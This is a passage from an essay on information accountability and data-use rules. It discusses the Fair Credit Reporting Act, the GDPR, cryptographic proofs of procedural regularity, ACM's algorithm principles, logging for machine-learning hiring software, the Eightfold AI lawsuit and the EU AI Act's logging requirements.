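Facebook also had trouble tracking data inside its own systems. In a 2021 document that the news site Motherboard published the next year, the company's privacy engineers wrote that they lacked adequate control over how those systems used data. They couldn't confidently promise outsiders that Facebook would not use a particular kind of data for a particular purpose, which is what a company promises when it accepts a use limit. They estimated that fixing this would take several years of investment.

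Collection can also go unnoticed, as Google's gathering of Wi-Fi signals did until 2010. But outside researchers can sometimes examine what an app or device sends to a company, while they have no comparable way to watch an employer make a decision.

Finding a violation may not be enough, because a company can argue that a use limit violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Hoofnagle thought rules on collection would not face this defence. In an essay that Library Chronicles' *Data use regulation* (2014) quotes at length, he suggested requiring companies to waive the defence by contract. At least one use limit has survived the argument. The credit bureau Trans Union challenged the credit-reporting law's ban on selling its data for target marketing and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2002.

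### The records that accountability needs

In their 2011 paper, Hendler, Feigenbaum and colleagues had addressed some of these problems by looking for cases where a rule fixed in advance would be too rigid and accountability could be used instead.

"Information Accountability" gives the example of a doctor who treats an emergency patient from another practice and normally has no right to see that patient's records. She enters her medical ID and a short description of the emergency, and the system gives her temporary access and logs both entries for auditors to check later. A doctor who invents an emergency risks her career. This arrangement gives the doctor records that strict access control would withhold, without exposing every patient's records as open access would. It works because access is normally closed, so each exception is noticeable and auditors have few to review.

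The paper defines accountability broadly. Someone is accountable under a policy if, whenever they violate it, "with some positive probability" they are or could be punished. Punishment means the violation leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To exclude luck, their situation is compared with one in which the violation and everything it caused are absent but unrelated events still happen.

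Suppose Bob steals a rare book, sells it for $5,000, crashes his car, and wins $10,000 in a lottery. Without the theft, he would still have crashed the car and won the lottery, but he wouldn't have the $5,000. A $3,000 fine would leave him $2,000 ahead, so it wouldn't count as punishment. A $25,000 fine that follows from his conviction would count, but not one that he has to pay whenever another customer buys a book, because the theft didn't cause it.

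This definition can apply even when nobody identifies the violator. The paper's example is an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who misstate what an item is worth to them do worse on average, even though nobody else learns that they misstated it. This would allow some accountability without tying every action to a name, although the emergency-access system does rely on the doctor's ID. But the example works because the auction's rules penalize lying, and it is hard to see what would similarly penalize an employer that misuses health information.

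The definition is also easy to meet, since even a tiny chance of punishment is enough, while deterrence usually requires a larger one. If Bob cares only about money and keeps the $5,000 either way, a $25,000 fine will deter him only if he has more than a one-in-five chance of having to pay it. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that "deterrence" might be a better general term than "accountability", partly because people associate accountability with identifying someone.

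"Information Accountability" also acknowledges that no one wants a record of every mouse click, but that it is unclear how anyone could prove compliance with a privacy policy without one. A log detailed enough to show who looked up Alice's searches might also reveal what she searched for. It would then be exposed to the same thieves, curious employees and government demands as the original data. Hiding or encrypting the sensitive parts would reduce the danger, but both are forms of access control.

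### The record of the credit-reporting law

The 2008 article presents the Fair Credit Reporting Act as evidence that use limits work without collection limits, but it oversimplifies the law. It says that others may use credit information only for credit or employment. Hoofnagle (2013), in *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, also lists insurance and a broad exception for legitimate business purposes in transactions that the consumer starts. The act does forbid any use it doesn't list, which makes it stricter than proposals to allow everything except certain harmful uses.

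The act also limits what bureaus keep and report. Hoofnagle recounts that before 1970 they gathered information on people's sexual orientation, drinking habits and unmarried partners, and that some investigators invented damaging stories. One of the law's main purposes was to stop the collection of "irrelevant" information. It requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and to delete disputed items they can't verify. Hoofnagle argues that these duties amount to a limit on collection, since gossip is hard to verify. The act also generally bars bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than ten years old and most other negative items more than seven years old, with exceptions for large loans and well-paid jobs.

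The article also overstates the duty to explain decisions. Under the act, an employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and a lender must name the bureau that supplied the report. The act doesn't require either to say which entry counted against the person, although a separate law on credit discrimination requires lenders to give their main reasons. If the employer had used a report, Alice would therefore get a copy but would still have to guess which part of it mattered.

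"Information Accountability" also says that nobody may use the data for marketing. Upturn's *Knowing the Score* (2014) found that bureaus avoid this restriction by selling slightly aggregated information, such as a household's finances instead of a person's. Advertisers can still use it to target people quite precisely. In 2012 Equifax settled FTC allegations that it had improperly sold data on people who were late with their mortgage payments, and that some of the data had reached firms marketing to people in financial distress. Equifax and its customers paid $1.6 million in total, and the FTC described Equifax's share as forfeiting the money it had made. Leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity, giving up only the proceeds would not count as punishment under the 2011 paper's definition.

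Hoofnagle describes the bureaus as unresponsive to the people in their files, who aren't the bureaus' customers and can't take their business elsewhere. The act even protected bureaus from defamation suits if they followed its rules. In 2000 the FTC sued all three major bureaus for failing to answer their phones, and alleged that more than a million calls to Experian and Trans Union had gone unanswered. Equifax paid a further fine a year later. All this was on record when the 2008 article called the law a success.

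The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study that academics carried out with the FTC, which reported it to Congress in December 2012. The study covered almost 3,000 credit reports on about 1,000 consumers. Participants reviewed their reports with a researcher's help and disputed the errors they found, and the researchers then checked whether corrections changed their credit scores. Hoofnagle reports that 26% had errors serious enough to affect their scores. For 5%, correcting the errors raised the score enough to qualify them for cheaper credit. The 5% figure is more reliable because it reflects corrections that the bureaus actually made.

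These figures show that the right to inspect a file lets people find and fix costly mistakes, and that many mistakes remain until someone looks. They don't show whether a stricter collection rule would have prevented some of them. The bureaus' handling of disputes has remained a problem, and in January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Equifax $15 million for failing to investigate them properly.

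Much of the trade in personal data falls outside the act. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing cited privacy researcher Pam Dixon's finding that most consumer scores other than credit scores had no similar protections.

### Both kinds of rule in one law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, combines limits on collection with accountability, two approaches that American policymakers have often treated as alternatives. Organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may hold only the data those purposes require, a principle called data minimisation. They must also be able to show that they comply, a requirement known as accountability.

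In an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, Bambauer says European law treats data like property, giving people exclusive control over the processing of data about them in most circumstances. This overstates their control, because consent is one of six legal grounds for processing. The others include performing a contract and pursuing an organisation's own legitimate interests.

The GDPR partly avoids the problem of recording every click. It requires organisations to record the types of data they process, their purposes and the recipients, but not each use. Although these records are less intrusive than the usage log that the 2008 article proposed, they wouldn't show why an employer turned Alice down. She could ask the employer for a copy of the data it held on her, but she would have to rely on it to answer honestly.

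A law that contains both kinds of rule is still difficult to enforce. In the April 2018 passage that Dissent quotes, Hoofnagle wrote that the Irish data protection commissioner was losing control over its supervision of American companies. A month later, the GDPR made that office the lead regulator for Facebook across the European Union.

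## What the article offers to debates on accountable algorithms

The employer who turned Alice down may never have read about her child, since some large employers now use software to score applicants before any person looks at them. If software scored her, she could object that the employer had no right to use certain information, such as her purchases of books about a childhood illness. She could also object that the decision was wrong, unfair or unexplained, whatever information went into it.

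Whether a program may use certain information is a separate question from whether it makes good decisions. A program that uses only a job applicant's work history might treat two years spent caring for her child as a sign of unreliability, which would be a poor decision based on a permitted use. A program that uses her purchases might correctly predict high costs for the company's health plan, and the use would still be wrong. "Information Accountability" addresses whether a rule allowed the use. It offers much less to someone who wants to know whether a score is accurate or whether it treats some groups worse than others.

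### Two lines of research

Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, call the 2008 article a "landmark publication" on accountability in computer science. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, credit it with popularising the term in the field. The research they list after it mostly concerns privacy, cryptographic protocols and cloud computing. They summarise the article slightly inaccurately, as a plan to make data leaks easy to trace so that the law can punish them, whereas the article argues that tracing the leak is the wrong way to think about Alice's case.

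Kacianka and Pretschner trace the term "algorithmic accountability" to a different source, a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos on how journalists might investigate algorithms that affect people's lives. Later work on the subject has examined software used in courts and policing. It typically borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under it, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or the general public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

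Bovens's definition is broader than the one in "Information Accountability", which judges a use against a given set of rules. Under his definition, a forum can demand a justification even where no rule exists yet. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for developers, goes further and includes a duty to mitigate harm. Kacianka and Pretschner discuss a narrower definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, in which accountability covers punishment for refusing to explain a decision but not for the decision itself. An employer who openly admitted rejecting Alice over her child's illness would satisfy this definition.

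At least one later text on AI builds on the 2008 article. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020), a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, cites it for the distinction between guaranteeing in advance that a system follows a policy and keeping records for a later audit. The chapter also cites the six authors' 2007 technical report when discussing rules that need interpretation, such as those on when copying counts as fair use. Kroll adds that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or fail to act on them.

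### Proving compliance without revealing the rule

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) challenge the idea that accountability depends on visibility, arguing that disclosing a program's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair. They cite a programming textbook by Abelson and Sussman but not "Information Accountability", which the two men also co-wrote, so any resemblance between the two articles is not evidence of influence.

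Their objections to disclosure are practical. Reading code is an unreliable way to predict what it will do. Heartbleed, a serious internet security flaw, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect. A tax agency that reveals how it spots fraud helps people avoid detection. And even if an agency publishes a rule in full, it may not have applied that rule in a particular case.

Kroll and colleagues also point out that a log is an ordinary file, which someone can rewrite to show events that never happened. This is a serious problem for the 2008 proposal, which depends on logs. They are doubtful, too, about leaving people to check decisions about themselves, as the credit-reporting law largely does. A borrower can spot a false debt in her own file, but the file won't show whether the lender refuses people like her more often than others. She also has little reason to report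 a mistake in her favour.

"Accountable Algorithms" proposes that organisations prove procedural regularity, meaning that they applied the same announced rules in every case. The organisation must fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. If the decision involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

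One tool for this is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A program takes a file and computes a short string and a separate opening key. The organisation publishes the string, which reveals nothing about the file. Later it can release the file and the key, and anyone can check that they match the string. The organisation can't feasibly produce a different file that also matches.

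Suppose an employer applies a rule *f* to an applicant's data *x* and gets the outcome *y*. The employer publishes one commitment to each. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In this case the statement is

*f*(*x*) = *y*

for the rule, data and outcome inside the three envelopes. An outsider can verify this without seeing any of them. If the employer uses the same commitment to *f* for every applicant, outsiders can also tell that everyone faced the same rule. In a lawsuit, a court could order the employer to open the envelopes.

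Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. Programming errors and lax management led the State Department to announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery. Some applicants also suspect that the government picks favourites, a suspicion that can expose winners to reprisals from people who think they collaborated with American agencies. Publishing the code wouldn't settle the matter, because the program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would choose different winners if someone ran it again. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy.

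Under the proposed redesign, the department would publish commitments to its code and to the applications. It would compute every random choice from a single starting number, or seed, *s*, which outside groups or a public ceremony would help generate. An auditor could then reproduce the result, *f*(*x*, *s*), exactly. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to prove that nobody added fake applications to the pool.

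Their method eases a problem that the 2008 article left open. A log detailed enough to prove compliance may expose the people it describes, but commitments let the public check the log while its contents stay secret. The organisation still has to keep those contents in case a court asks for them, so they could still be stolen. The proof also covers only what someone enters into the system. If a manager looked Alice up online and then gave her a low interview mark, the employer could still prove that it had processed the mark correctly.

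Procedural regularity does not make a rule good, as Kroll and colleagues stress. An employer could consistently reject every parent of a sick child. But the tools that verify procedural regularity can also certify simple properties of a rule, such as that it takes no medical information as an input. That would come close to the use limits that "Information Accountability" favours, and nobody outside the company would have to see the rule.

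Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from society and not from the code. One alternative is to audit the outcomes. Kroll and colleagues think audits are too weak to rely on alone, partly because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because of their racial pattern. The ruling makes it risky to reverse results, but an employer can still design its next test with fairness in mind, and an audit of the last one would help.

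### The computing profession's principles

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose magazine published the 2008 article, has since issued two statements on algorithms. Its US policy council approved the first in early 2017, and a joint version with its European counterpart followed on 25 May, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The ACM US Technology Policy Committee (2022) lists the statement's seven principles as awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing.

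Several of the 2017 statement's recommendations resemble proposals in "Information Accountability" but serve a somewhat different purpose. The article proposes provenance records so that someone can check whether a rule permits a particular use of information. The 2017 statement recommends that developers describe how they gathered their training data, mainly to uncover bias. The two are closer on auditability, since the statement recommends recording models, data and decisions so that investigators can examine them when they suspect harm.

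The statement's approach to redress is broader. It calls for people to be able to challenge a decision that harms them, even if every use of their data was lawful. It also holds institutions responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain in detail how those algorithms work. This last principle matters a great deal for modern AI, and the 2008 article has no equivalent.

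ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022) opens with the observation that machines now make many decisions about jobs and credit, often without "further substantive review by humans". It expands the list to nine principles, including legitimacy and competency, minimizing harm, and security and privacy. Data provenance no longer has its own heading, though the statement still calls for developers to document how they chose their data. It also pairs auditability with contestability, the ability to challenge an outcome.

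Hendler's senior posts in this part of ACM don't mean that he wrote either statement. He became chair of ACM's US policy committee in 2018 and of its global Technology Policy Council in 2021. The 2017 statement came before both appointments, when Stuart Shapiro chaired the US group, according to ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*. The global council released the 2022 statement the year after Hendler became its chair, but Clarkson University (2022) names one of its own professors, Jeanna Matthews, as one of the two lead authors.

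### What a trained model leaves out of the record

In the MIT system for the John Doe case, an official who disagreed with a conclusion could have traced the stored reasoning back to the faulty step. Much of today's decision software instead uses machine learning, in which developers give a program many past examples and the program adjusts a set of internal numbers until its outputs fit them. A large model may use millions of those numbers to calculate a new applicant's score.

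A computer could record all of this arithmetic, but the record wouldn't contain a step such as "her child is ill, so reject her". The reasoning tools in the 2008 proposal need a step like that to compare with a rule. If a company had tended to reject people with purchases like Alice's, a model trained on its decisions could learn to do the same, even without being given any information about what the purchases meant.

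This also weakens the certificate that a rule takes no medical information as an input. Kroll and colleagues explain that removing a forbidden attribute often fails because other data can stand in for it, as postcodes can for race. An investigator could get good evidence of whether Alice's purchases affected her score by deleting them and running the model again. This test works less well for characteristics such as race, because they shape so much of a person's life that, as Kroll argues, changing only that entry rarely describes a realistic person.

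Records of where the training data came from can reveal problems that the model's own calculations don't. Kroll describes a model built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others, although doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had a rule that sent these patients straight to intensive care, where closer treatment improved their chances. The model had learned a real pattern in the data, and only someone who knew how the hospital treated the patients could see why it was misleading.

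Logs also remain useful if they record the right information. Kacianka and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which its owner later finds broken. The robot's log records a collision, but the robot could have hit a wall, the vase, or a cat that then jumped into the vase. Logging the robot's position every five seconds might have settled the question, but the designers hadn't thought to do so. The researchers conclude that logs should be truthful, complete and tamper-proof, and that people must be able to add new kinds of entry later.

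For hiring software, a good log would include the version of the model, the data it received, the score, and what the recruiter did next. A protocol such as OTrace could add a record of how the data reached the employer. With these records, an investigator could establish what information the employer had given the software and reproduce the score. The investigator would still need other methods to find out why the model produced that score, or whether it was fair.

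### Hiring software under current law

A lawsuit filed in California on 20 January 2026 tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the 2008 article used as a model, covers software that ranks job applicants. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which makes a hiring platform. They allege that the company gathers data from social media and other online sources and sells tools for ranking candidates (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*). Its customers include Microsoft and Chevron. The software allegedly scores an applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 (Epstein Becker Green, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*). It also allegedly labels people, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before anyone reads their applications (Akin Gump 2026, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over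 Data Use*).

The applicants argue that the score is a "consumer report", the act's term for the files that credit bureaus sell. If so, they would be entitled to notice, a request for their permission and a way to dispute errors. Eightfold rejects this, and in April 2026 it asked the federal judge now hearing the case to dismiss the claims. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that its software analyses information applicants provide, for employers' internal use, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency.

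The two sides therefore disagree partly about where the data came from, which a provenance record would show. Such a record might not decide the case, because the act covers companies that assemble *or evaluate* information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold could lose even if all its data came from the applicants, or win if the court accepts that it only supplies software.

A victory for the applicants would meet some of the 2008 article's demands. Someone in Alice's position would learn that a report existed, see it and could correct mistakes in it. The act would still not require the employer to explain the rejection, nor would it bar the employer from considering her child's illness.

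The case also does not address whether the scores are fair. CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026) notes that this lawsuit concerns privacy, while most lawsuits over AI concern bias. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a bias case, applicants allege that another company's screening software discriminates. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claims under California's employment discrimination law because they had adequately alleged a connection to California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She did not decide whether the software discriminates.

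The European Union's AI Act requires logs, which "Information Accountability" called for in 2008. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most software for screening job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The rules for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest.

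The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For hiring software, Article 12 doesn't specify that they must include each applicant's data or the purpose of each use, so a company might comply with a much less detailed record than the 2008 article proposed. Article 12 also gives applicants no right to see the logs. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This is closer to the justification that "Information Accountability" called for when someone takes an adverse action. The act generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, so if an applicant challenges a rejection a year later, the company may have already deleted them.
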